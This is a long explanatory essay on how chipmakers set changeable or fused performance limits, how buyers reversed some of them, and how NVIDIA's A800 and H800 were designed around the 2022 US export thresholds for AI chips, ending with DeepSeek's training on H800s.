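The United States restricted exports of strong encryption partly to delay its spread abroad, where it would make intelligence work harder, according to a 1996 report from the National Academies. The strength of a cipher depends in part on the length of its key, the secret number that locks and unlocks the data, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. At the end of 1996 the government began to allow exports of products with 56-bit keys if the exporter promised to develop key recovery, a way to access the data without the user's key. American companies could sell much stronger products at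 home.

HP wanted to build one product for every country, under a scheme it called the International Cryptography Framework. The company described the scheme to a Senate subcommittee in June 1996, and Finney (1996) quoted an account of the testimony on a mailing list. The products would contain encryption of several types and strengths, "all non-functional". A customer would obtain a smart card the size of a postage stamp, which HP called a policy card, to turn on the functions that both the exporting and importing governments allowed.

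*International cryptography framework* (Klemba and Merckling, 1997), the patent on the scheme, divides it into four parts: a "national flag card", a cryptographic unit that holds the card, a host computer that holds the unit, and a security server on the network that works with them. By November 1996 HP was calling the card a Policy Activation Token, which could also be software that the customer downloaded. Servers run in line with national policy would issue the tokens, and each token would turn on particular algorithms for particular uses. If a government changed its rules, customers could keep the hardware and get new tokens.

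HP said in its press release that the units, which could handle keys of any length, were exportable because they were "disabled until a Policy Activation Token activates them". Broiles (1996), in *HP announcement*, copied this statement to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people who wanted strong encryption to be freely available. He suspected that officials wanted to be able to turn off strong encryption at sensitive moments, just as they could at the time reduce the accuracy of GPS.

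The US government accepted HP's argument. Hedberg (1997), in *HP's International Cryptography Framework*, called the framework the strongest encryption system the government had yet approved for export. In February 1998 HP, which had renamed the technology VerSecure, received a broader licence to export hardware with keys of up to 128 bits to Britain, Germany, France, Denmark and Australia. Tech Monitor reported that the licence did not require key recovery. A 128-bit key has 2^72 (nearly five billion trillion) times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. The news report *HP Wins Strong Encryption Export Approval* (1998) described the licence as the broadest yet for strong encryption.

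The exported hardware contained the full capability, so the arrangement depended on the lock. Anyone who could forge a token or bypass the check could have used the unit at full strength. In the terms used for chips, HP had put the limit in a changeable setting, and the government had agreed to judge the product with that setting in force. The government took less risk than this might suggest, because all five countries were close allies.

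In October 1998 HP and its partners announced plans to put VerSecure on a chip for personal computers. *Dial-A-Strength Crypto on a Chip* (1998) reports that software developers would pay for the system through licence fees and that local policies could change after the sale.

In January 2000 the US government relaxed the rules for everyone. The announcement, *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, describes a technical review before sale, simpler reporting afterwards, and a separate check on exports of strong encryption to foreign governments. Companies could now sell strong encryption abroad much more easily, without shipping it switched off, so they had little reason left to pay for tokens and policy servers.

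### As sold or as it could become

Officials could reasonably rate HP's units by what they could do when sold, because buyers couldn't unlock their encryption without a token. That method failed for the Challenge, because its owner could upgrade it just by buying a few boards. A threshold in operations per second is ambiguous in both cases unless officials specify whether it applies to the product as sold or to what it could become.

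By 2001 the US control list contained parts of both answers. *Category 3* of the Commerce Control List covered microprocessors of 6,500 MTOPS or more if they worked on numbers of at least 32 bits. It also covered slower ones if their ports were fast enough to connect them in a parallel computer, which is a test of what a buyer could build. If a maker had "unalterably programmed" a chip for a specific function in another piece of equipment, officials went by the status of that equipment. Chips that someone could reprogram did not get this treatment, and the government's first rule for AI chips, in 2022, included chips that were "programmable to have" a restricted data rate.

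## 2000 to 2022: fuses, firmware locks and buyers who reversed them

The US control list uses the phrase "unalterably programmed", which makes sense only if a maker can fix a chip's function permanently. In 2000 makers usually did this with a laser, which could reach a die only before packaging. They therefore set many limits on the package, on the circuit board or in software, and buyers found ways to lift a good number of them. Over the next two decades makers moved more limits into electrical fuses, which they could burn at the end of testing.

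### Burning and reading a fuse

A laser fuse is a thin metal link on the die that the factory can evaporate with a laser. A circuit later checks which links are gone. According to *Product specific sub-micron e-fuse reliability and design qualification*, an IBM paper, designers had to keep other fuses clear of each link in case the beam strayed, and usually had to leave a cavity to catch the debris. The links also could not shrink much below the laser's wavelength, about a thousandth of a millimetre, so they wasted more space as the circuits around them got smaller. Makers used the laser before packaging, so they could not use it to record the results of the final tests.

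Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002), in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*, described a fuse that is blown electrically, without a laser. It is a strip of silicon about a thousandth of a millimetre long, thinly coated with cobalt silicide, which conducts well. A transistor next to the strip blows the fuse by passing up to 10 milliamps through it for 200 microseconds. The strip heats to an estimated 850°C, and the current pushes cobalt atoms towards one end. This is electromigration, which engineers normally try to prevent because it ruins a chip's wiring. In the fuse, it leaves part of the strip with almost no cobalt, which raises the strip's resistance from 120 ohms to a few million.

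The burn needs a gentle pulse to give a stable result. When the engineers used a stronger pulse, the strip ruptured within about five microseconds, and ruptured fuses behave inconsistently and can change as the chip heats and cools. To read the fuse, a circuit passes a small current through it, and a latch (a circuit that holds one bit) records whether the resistance is low or high. The two values are so far apart that the reading circuit can be simple. A burned fuse's high resistance also keeps the reading current too weak to carry the cobalt back, so reading the fuse does not undo the burn.

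The strip uses the same layers as ordinary transistors, so the factory needs no extra steps. *A Compact eFUSE Programmable Array Memory for SOI CMOS*, a later IBM paper, describes a block of about 4,000 fuses that take 20 microseconds each to burn. A tester could burn the whole block one fuse at a time in less than a tenth of a second.

Kothandaraman and colleagues used their fuses to repair a 16-megabit memory. The pattern of burned fuses determined which faulty parts the chip replaced with spares. *IBM Introduces Chip Morphing Technology* (2004), the company's announcement, describes a chip that monitors itself and burns fuses to route around faults. Design & Reuse's *IBM introduces chip morphing technology* reports that IBM also promised to tailor a chip's performance to a particular customer, repeatedly if necessary and even after the chip had shipped. Each fuse can burn only once, so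 every later change needs unused fuses. *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE)* (Robson, Cestero and colleagues, 2007) also lists chip identification and authentication among the established uses.

### From the fuse to the limit

When a chip powers up, a small circuit reads the fuses before any program runs and copies their values into registers, tiny storage locations that the rest of the chip can read. A value can directly control a fixed circuit, such as a switch that cuts the clock signal to a core. Firmware can also use the values to identify which product the chip is meant to be and set its clock speed and power limit.

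A firmware lock depends on the chip's check of the firmware's signature, which fuses can strengthen. Gibb, an engineer at a company that takes chips apart to study them, writes in *A Look at Metal eFuses* (2015) that metal eFuses can hold program code, configuration data and cryptographic keys. If a maker burns the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, into fuses on the die, an owner cannot swap in a different key and load edited firmware.

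A valid signature proves who issued the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the maker still wants people to use it. If the maker once signed a version without a limit, the chip will always accept that version unless it also refuses versions below a certain number. Fuses can also store that number. The maker burns one more fuse with each important update, and the owner cannot lower the count.

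Limits on a circuit board have a further weakness. Companies other than the chipmaker design most motherboards and write much of the firmware on them, and they sell more boards if the boards get more out of a cheap processor.

### Graphics cards and hidden cores

In 2002 the graphics company ATI sold the Radeon 9500, which used the same die as its more expensive Radeon 9700 but had four of the eight pixel pipelines (the units that calculate the colour of each dot on the screen) switched off. The driver used a marker outside the die to identify the chip as a 9500, and owners turned the pipelines back on with a modified driver. Some effectively got a 9700, while others got a screen full of errors because the extra pipelines were faulty.

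Eight years later, buyers did the same thing through firmware. AMD, which had bought ATI, sold the Radeon HD 6950 with 1,408 of the die's 1,536 arithmetic units enabled. Within weeks of its launch in December 2010, owners found that they could enable the rest by installing the firmware of the higher model, the HD 6970. This worked on many of the early cards but failed on most later ones, which had the extra units disabled in hardware.

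Buyers of AMD's processors got an even better bargain. The Phenom II die had four cores, but AMD also sold it with one or two disabled, as the three-core X3 and the two-core X2. In early 2009 the Korean website Playwares reported that Advanced Clock Calibration, a motherboard setting for fine-tuning clock speeds, also turned on the disabled core of an X3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II*, the setting turned a $135 processor into one that sold for $190.

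Unlocking the hidden core didn't work for everyone. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, listed three conditions: the core had to be sound enough to run, the motherboard had to have a particular AMD support chip, and the processor had to come from a certain batch. Buyers could check the last two. The only way to check the first was to turn the core on and run demanding programs for an hour or two.

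A motherboard setting could override the limit, so fixed circuits on the die were not enforcing it, whatever was recorded in the fuses. AMD therefore had to rely on motherboard makers to block the override. It pressed them for a quick fix, but months later TechPowerUp found that boards with AMD's own newest chipset still allowed the override. One MSI board could turn a two-core Phenom II X2 550 into a four-core processor. The site called the precedent "almost deliberate" and saw it as a selling point for AMD. That may be right, because although AMD lost up to $55 on each buyer who would otherwise have paid for four cores, it also gained customers who might have bought from Intel.

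There is little good data on how many chips could be unlocked. TechPowerUp's *Easy guide to unlock AMD Phenom II CPU* reports trying three X2 550s and one X3 720, of which two ran stably. From so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II X2 555 Vs. Pentium G6950* describes a two-core chip that ran well with all four cores, at a top speed only 200 megahertz lower than with two. But AMD had supplied that chip for review, and the reviewer warned that readers might not be as lucky. Tom's Hardware declined to guess how often the disabled part of such a product is actually defective. If about half of the chips could be unlocked, that would fit a mix of flawed and good dies.

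AMD also disabled level-3 cache, a shared store of fast memory, on some processors. The Athlon II X4, a four-core processor that cost less than $150, was supposed to use a smaller die without this cache. TechPowerUp reported that some early batches used the Phenom II die instead, with its 6 megabytes of level-3 cache switched off, and that the same motherboard setting could restore it. AMD had probably started selling the cheap model before it had enough of the smaller dies.

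Intel went from a firmware limit to a fused one within months. Its desktop processors of late 2021 contained circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that handle 512 bits at once, but Intel didn't offer them as a feature. Several motherboard makers added a setting that turned the circuits on. Intel then released firmware that blocked them, but owners could avoid the block by keeping the older version. In early 2022 Intel began to fuse the circuits off in new chips. Chips already sold kept their usable circuits, as the early HD 6950s did.

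### Paying the maker to lift a limit

Some makers sold the unlocking themselves. In September 2010 Intel began a trial with the Pentium G6951, a $99 PC processor. For another $50, a buyer could raise its cache from three megabytes to four and turn on Hyper-Threading, which lets each of the two cores run two programs at once (TechPowerUp, *Intel Wants $50 for Software Unlock of CPU Features*, 2010). According to Ubergizmo's *Intel Processor Performance Upgrade Card Boosts Your Chip For $50* (2010), a reader saw the upgrade card on sale at Best Buy, as part of a pilot in parts of Canada, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States.

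The card carried a code. According to eWeek, the owner ran a small installer program, typed in the code and restarted the computer. Intel said it wanted to give PC users more choice and an upgrade that needed no professional. In 1991, upgrading the cheap 486SX had meant paying for a second, complete 486 die. Now the better processor was already in the machine, and each upgrade cost Intel almost nothing.

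Intel could have set the limit with fuses, since Gibb's company found electrical fuses used as one-time memory in that generation of its processors. But Intel couldn't have sold an upgrade to lift a permanent limit. The trade press attacked the idea of charging buyers again for circuits they already owned. In 2011 Intel extended the offer to three newer processors, as HotHardware's *Intel to Sell "Upgrade Cards" for Select Sandy Bridge Processors* reported, and it dropped the programme soon afterwards.

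Intel tried again with servers, giving details of Intel On Demand in late 2022 and launching it with the fourth generation of its Xeon processors in January 2023. These processors had accelerators on the die, which are circuits built for one kind of job, such as compressing data, copying it or spreading network traffic across cores. On most models, Intel left some accelerators off until the customer paid. It also charged to enlarge the chip's secure enclaves, areas of memory that the rest of the system cannot read.

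Intel offered two ways to pay. Under the activation model, the customer bought a permanent licence, with the server or later. Under the consumption model, the customer paid for metered use. Companies such as Lenovo and Supermicro sold these options with their servers. Intel announced no prices at the launch, according to TechRadar's *Intel officially launches its pay-as-you-go CPU platform*.

Intel argued that customers could spread the cost and add features once they had software that used them. The scheme also spared Intel from listing a separate model for each combination of features. Five features that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, and Intel already listed 52 models of the processor. In its review, *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward*, ServeTheHome objected that Intel had not cut the price of the processors to make up for the locked features. The reviewer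 compared this to charging extra for a razor because it can use premium blades.

*Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), an Intel engineer's notes on code for the Linux operating system, describes the technical design. The processor keeps an authentication key in a small rewritable memory on the chip. To turn on a feature, the owner loads a token issued by Intel for that feature. The processor checks the token against the key and then changes its own configuration. Hewlett-Packard's encryption units of the 1990s worked in much the same way, but governments set the policy for those units, whereas Intel's features depended on the customer's payment.

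The limit is a setting that can be changed, but the customer can't use the locked circuits without Intel's help. As long as the token system is secure, these circuits add nothing to the chip's attainable performance, even though they are on the die. A regulator who rated such a processor by its performance as sold would have to trust both the lock and Intel's choice of whom to sell tokens to.

Intel ended On Demand quietly. It archived the supporting code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and no longer maintains it. It also took most of the documents off its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The next generation of Xeons doesn't have the scheme. There is no sign that anyone broke the lock. In *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, a news article of early 2026, Killian hoped somebody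 would find a way to unlock the processors once Intel stopped issuing licences, which suggests he knew of no way to do it then.

### NVIDIA's limit on mining

The limits described so far disabled part of the chip or a general feature. In 2021 NVIDIA tried to slow down one particular program while leaving the card at full speed for everything else.

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant running huge numbers of trial calculations, called hashes, in a race to add the next batch of transactions to its records. Graphics cards were good at this, and a card's earnings depended on its hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). When the price of Ethereum rose in late 2020 and 2021, miners bought cards in bulk and many gamers could not find any.

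In February 2021, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new GeForce RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of cards, called CMP, which had no display outputs. NVIDIA said it wanted to get GeForce cards to gamers.

Nvidia had other reasons too. Smith, a journalist at the hardware site AnandTech, pointed out that the CMP cards cost more and did not compete directly with GeForce, and that cards which never went into mining could not flood the second-hand market when the boom ended, as had happened in 2018. Miners had little reason to switch voluntarily. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed the best CMP card at 86 MH/s for 320 watts, against 98 MH/s for 224 watts from the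 GeForce RTX 3080. The two figures came from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

NVIDIA never published the details of how it detected Ethereum mining. In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021), Smith explained that mining, unlike most other work, does little arithmetic, and its speed depends almost entirely on how fast the card can fetch data from random places in memory. A driver can recognise that pattern without knowing which program is running. Smith had not seen the limit trigger in anything else on the RTX 3060. The limit did not change the arithmetic units or their clocks, so a limited card would have had the same total processing performance (TPP) as an unlimited one.

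NVIDIA tied the RTX 3060's mining limit to the hardware because miners could have edited a limit that was only in the driver. The company told PC Gamer that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver" and described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The card would run only with a driver signed by NVIDIA, and every signed driver for the RTX 3060 contained the limit.

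That remained true for less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February. In March NVIDIA released a driver for software developers, version 470.05, without the complete limiter. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that two German websites tried it and found that the card mined at its full rate. NVIDIA confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. But copies were already in circulation, and the cards would accept them indefinitely because the driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date.

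The damage was limited in some ways. The driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. It also left other checks in place, including one on the speed of the card's connection to the rest of the computer, so some mining set-ups still ran slowly. Smith estimated that an unlimited card would make a profit of about $5 a day, enough to repay its $329 list price in 66 days. A limited card, with half the hash rate and the same hourly electricity bill, would take more than twice as long, which could still tempt a buyer who expected the boom to last.

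NVIDIA couldn't recall the driver, so it changed the cards. From May 2021 it made RTX 3060s with new firmware that did not work with the older drivers. It also put the limit on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which had sold for months without it. Wuebbling wrote in an NVIDIA post, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that the change did not affect cards people had already bought and that the boxes of the new ones would be labeled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. NVIDIA left its most expensive model, the RTX 3090, unlimited because fewer miners wanted it.

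The limiter on the new cards held mining to half speed for less than three months. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that a new version of the mining program NBMiner had raised the rate from 50 percent of full speed to between 68 and 70 percent. The program avoided whatever triggered the limiter, without changing the driver or the firmware. Another program, T-Rex, mined a second cryptocurrency at the same time to use the 30 percent of the card's capacity that the limiter still left idle.

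In early 2022 an extortion group, Lapsus$, stole data from NVIDIA and demanded that it release its drivers as open-source software. ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* reports that the group claimed to have information on the mining limit. Scammers also exploited interest in removing the limit, and one supposed "unlocker" was malware.

The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (8 May 2022) reported that the mining company NiceHash had announced software that completely lifted the limit on some cards. Tom's Hardware tested it and confirmed the claim in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Two models released in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, had a revised limiter and stayed slow for only a few more weeks. An update then brought both to 90 percent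 of their unrestricted mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method of verifying transactions that needs no mining. About a month later NVIDIA released drivers that no longer applied the limit. *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022) lists them as versions 522.25 for Windows and 520.56.06 for Linux. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* noted that the release notes did not mention the change. Some commenters thought NVIDIA wanted to sell old stock to miners, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found that unlikely, since mining no longer made money even at full speed.

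Reported speeds from each stage:

| When | Card | With the limit (MH/s) | Afterwards (MH/s) | What changed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 | 25 | 45–50 | NVIDIA's developer driver | Notebookcheck |
| August 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 40.5 | NBMiner update | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 | 108–110 | NiceHash software | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 | 103 | NVIDIA's new driver | PC Gamer |

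PC Gamer mined Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. In both tests of the RTX 3080 Ti, the "limited" speed was about 70 percent of the final speed. NVIDIA had advertised a 50 percent cut, so the limited speeds probably include partial workarounds already built into the mining programs.

In the limiter's first months, an LHR card earned miners half as much as an older card of the same model, and for most of the following year about 70 percent as much. The limiter affected the shortage of cards less than the fall in cryptocurrency prices did. By May 2022, an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day even without the limiter and would have needed almost a year to pay for itself.

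### Which limits held

In all of these reversals, the owners, or the maker on their behalf, changed software, firmware or a setting on the board, and nobody repaired a burned fuse. The HD 6950 and Intel's AVX-512 circuits are the clearest evidence that where the limit is set matters. Each product had a changeable limit first and a fixed one later, and the unlocking mostly stopped once the limit was fixed.

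Hardware sites report successful unlocks and rarely write about firmware locks that held, so published cases make changeable limits look weaker than they are. For fuses, the same bias should make a lack of reports informative. A cheap way to restore fused cores would have been worth money to millions of owners, and the sites that covered every Phenom II motherboard would have covered it too. The lack of such coverage is fairly good evidence that ordinary owners had no such method, but only weak evidence about what a laboratory could do by opening the package and working on the silicon.

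Intel On Demand could be changed after sale, yet its limits apparently held for its whole commercial life. Its buyers ran servers under warranty and support contracts and would have gained only faster data compression, so few had much reason to attack it. Cryptocurrency miners had a stronger reason to break the mining limits on graphics cards, because any increase in hash rate raised their income. Software companies such as NiceHash could also spread the cost of an attack over thousands of customers.

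A restriction based on a fixed value can also be bypassed if software enforces it. In 2021 a programmer published code that let owners of ordinary GeForce cards share one card among several virtual machines, a feature that NVIDIA sold with its professional models. The driver checked the card's identity number before allowing this. The code gave the driver a different number without changing the one on the card.

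Makers have kept using changeable limits despite this record, partly because they can't reverse a fuse either. In October 2022 NVIDIA was able to restore full mining speed to several million cards with an ordinary driver update. If it had used fuses, those cards and any unsold stock would have stayed slow at mining after the reason for the limit had gone.

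## October 2022 to October 2023: the first AI chip thresholds, the A800 and the H800

In October 2022, the US government published its first performance thresholds for AI chips. NVIDIA kept its Chinese customers by selling them versions of its best chips with slower links between chips.

NVIDIA had some warning. On 26 August the US government told it to get a licence before sending China or Russia the A100, its leading AI chip since 2020, or the forthcoming H100. The order also covered any future NVIDIA chip that roughly matched the A100 in peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, according to the securities filing in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. NVIDIA expected the order to put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter. Mainland China accounted for 26 percent of its revenue in its 2022 financial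 year, according to TechNode (2022).

### Two tests joined by "and"

On 7 October BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that applied to every chipmaker and added an entry, ECCN 3A090, to the US control list. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that met the entry's criteria, and BIS would normally refuse. BIS's stated reason was that China's military used advanced chips and supercomputers to plan operations and to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and that China used AI to monitor its citizens.

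The entry contained a link test and a computing test, and it covered a chip only if the chip met both.

The link test applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 gigabytes per second or more. This rate was the combined speed of all the chip's connections, counting traffic in both directions, so a chip that could send 300 gigabytes per second while receiving another 300 met the threshold. BIS excluded connections to volatile memory, such as the fast memory in the chip's own package.

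The computing test multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. This measure was the forerunner of TPP and gives the same figure for the chips discussed here. The threshold was 4,800, which BIS said a chip would just meet if it did 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

Both examples are close to the A100, which NVIDIA advertised at 624 trillion 8-bit or 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The A100's score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent above the threshold, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set both thresholds to fit the A100, as it had in the August order.

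The entry covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a maker could take a chip out of it by getting below either one. The H100 scored 16,000 on computing power, and its links carried 900 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA would have had to cut the chip's computing power by 70 percent to get below the computing threshold, but its link speed by only a third to get below the link threshold. The entry set no ceiling on computing power alone, so a chip ten times as powerful as the H100 would have needed no licence under 3A090 if its links had stayed below 600 gigabytes per second.

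### What "programmable to have" covers

The words "or are programmable to have" matter when a maker sells a chip below its full speed. If the maker has burned fuses to slow the links, the words make no difference, because nobody can program the chip back to the higher speed. But if the links can run at 600 gigabytes per second and a driver holds them to 400, the owner could install a different driver. The chip is then programmable to have 600 and meets the link test, even though it has 400 as sold. For links, then, BIS considered a chip's attainable performance, not just its enabled performance.

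Limits in signed firmware are harder to classify. Only the maker can raise such a limit, but it can do so even after the chip has reached China. The entry does not specify who must be able to do the programming. A strict reading would cover any chip whose links the maker could later speed up with an update, while a lenient one would consider only what the buyer could do. The government took the lenient view of HP's encryption units in the 1990s, though those went to close allies.

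BIS did not define the phrase in the entry or mention it in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), published three weeks later. BIS may have been thinking mainly of field-programmable logic devices, which are on its list of covered types. Buyers configure the circuits of these chips themselves, so the chips' speed depends on the configuration. One company or group later complained to BIS that such chips have no inherent capacity to communicate or calculate, which made the thresholds hard to apply.

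A technical note to the entry supported the opposite reading. Under the note, BIS would assume a chip's transfer rate to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure". The maker of the driver-limited chip would print 400 in its brochure, so the chip's rate would be 400 under the note but 600 under the entry itself. The entry is probably the better guide, since the note only sets out an assumption, but an exporter who wanted to rely on a changeable setting had no clear answer.

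The computing test had no equivalent phrase. It was based on the highest speed theoretically possible with all of the chip's processing elements running at once, and BIS again assumed that the manufacturer's claim was correct. The wording does not specify whether an arithmetic unit switched off by software still counts as a processing element.

### The A800 and the H800

On 7 November 2022 NVIDIA confirmed that it was selling a new chip, the A800, in China, after Reuters found Chinese server makers advertising it. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, compared a Chinese distributor's specifications for the A800 with those of the A100 and reported that the A800's links carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. NVIDIA said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed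 it". The phrase "cannot be programmed to exceed it" closely follows the wording of the entry.

In March 2023 NVIDIA released the H800, a version of the H100 with slower chip-to-chip links for export to China. An industry source in China told Reuters that the links ran at about half the H100's speed (*Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*), and Data Center Dynamics put them at around 300 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used the chip, gives a firmer figure. It reports that NVIDIA cut the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and also reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance.

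| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Peak speed × bit length | 4,992 | 4,992 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Covered by the October 2022 entry | Yes | No | Yes | No |

NVIDIA could sell the H800 in China without a licence, though it had more than three times the computing power of the A100, which needed one. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800.

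The cut to 64-bit arithmetic does not affect the computing score. The most likely reason for it is that the same rule also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. At NVIDIA's preliminary figure of 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second for each H100, about 1,670 of them would reach the 64-bit limit. Zhao and colleagues say both cuts were made for regulatory compliance.

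### How NVIDIA slowed the links

NVIDIA has published little about the method. It declined to tell Reuters how the H800 differed from the H100, and it would not comment on whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800.

NVIDIA must have used the A100's die for the A800, unless it had started designing a new one long before the August order arrived. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. Even if that means NVIDIA's own financial quarter, which ended in October, the company had at most about nine weeks after the order, too little time for a new design to reach production. Judging only from its specifications, Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, thought the A800 looked like a "repackaged A100".

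An A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes per second each and an H100 has eighteen, so the 400 gigabytes per second of the A800 and H800 equals the bandwidth of eight links. NVIDIA may have switched off four links on the A800 and ten on the H800, but slowing every link to reach the same total would look identical on a specification sheet.

NVIDIA could have kept slightly more link speed on both chips. The entry counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs, which on a plain reading includes its ordinary connection to the rest of the server. On the H100 that connection carries 128 gigabytes per second, so the H800 totals 528. One more link would have raised the total to 578, and two more would have raised it to 628, above the threshold. The A800 had more room because the A100's server connection is half as fast. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised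 the possibility that NVIDIA had left a gap so that it could sell a 500-gigabyte version the next year.

HotHardware also guessed that the A800 had a lock like the mining limit on NVIDIA's graphics cards. That comparison would not reassure a regulator, because NVIDIA's own developer driver had removed the mining limit within three weeks. If the A800's limit was in signed firmware, a similar mistake or a stolen key could have removed it. Neither could have removed a limit burned into fuses. The statement that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed it" doesn't settle which method NVIDIA used, because it is true of fuses and also of signed firmware if only the buyer's programming counts.

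The best evidence that the limit on the H800's link speed held comes from DeepSeek. Its engineers write unusually low-level code for NVIDIA's chips and had thousands of H800s, and full-speed links would have saved them a great deal of work. In 2025 they still described the links as running at 400 gigabytes per second and explained at length how they had redesigned their training software for that speed. A company that had removed the limit might keep quiet about it, but it would have had less reason to do that redesign.

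### What slower links cost

A job that fits on one chip runs as fast on an H800 as on an H100, unless it needs 64-bit arithmetic. The H800 is slower when several chips work on one model and have to wait for each other's results.

In an invented example, a group of H100s repeats a training step that takes 100 milliseconds, 80 for computing and 20 for exchanging data over the links. On H800s the exchange takes 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long, or 45 milliseconds, so the step takes 125. The buyer waits a quarter longer or, if the work divides well, uses a quarter more chips. In general, if the exchange takes a share f of the time on H100s, H800s take (1 + 1.25 × f) times as long. At a share of 5 percent, the penalty is only about 6 percent.

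This assumes that the chips stop computing while they exchange data. If they can compute one piece of work while sending the results of another, the step takes as long as the slower of the two activities. In the example, that is 80 milliseconds on either chip. The H800 is slower only when its data exchange takes longer than the computing.

### Training on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek's engineers aimed for that second situation. Their model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at one byte each, these would not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s, so the company had to spread the model over many servers.

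The model's design added to the traffic between chips. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that large parts of it are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and only a few of them handle any given token (a word or piece of a word). About 37 billion parameters are active for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the experts are spread across chips, so each chip has to send its tokens to the chips holding the experts they need and then collect the results. DeepSeek's design therefore needed less arithmetic, which the H800 could do at full speed, but more communication between chips, which NVIDIA had slowed.

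DeepSeek's engineers first reduced their use of the slow links. They trained the model without tensor parallelism, a common method that splits the calculations of a single layer across several chips, which then have to exchange results within every layer. This required using each chip's memory very sparingly, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

They also added capacity through network cards. Each server had eight, one for each H800, and each card could carry 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, a quarter of the H800's link speed of 200. The cards are separate products, so buying faster ones did not change the chip's rating.

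The largest gain came from exchanging data between chips while they were computing. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into stages on different chips, and batches of text pass through the stages in sequence. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds in batches from both ends of the sequence and transfers data for one batch while the chips compute on another. DeepSeek reports that most of the communication overlapped with computing, which brought the overhead of exchanging tokens between experts close to zero.

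According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek reserved some of each chip's core blocks to manage the traffic, which left fewer for training the model. DualPipe also has to keep two copies of the model's parameters in memory. The same review cites later work showing that feeding batches in from both ends was unnecessary.

Finally, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers for much of the training, to speed up both the arithmetic and the exchange of data. DeepSeek described this as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for a model that large.

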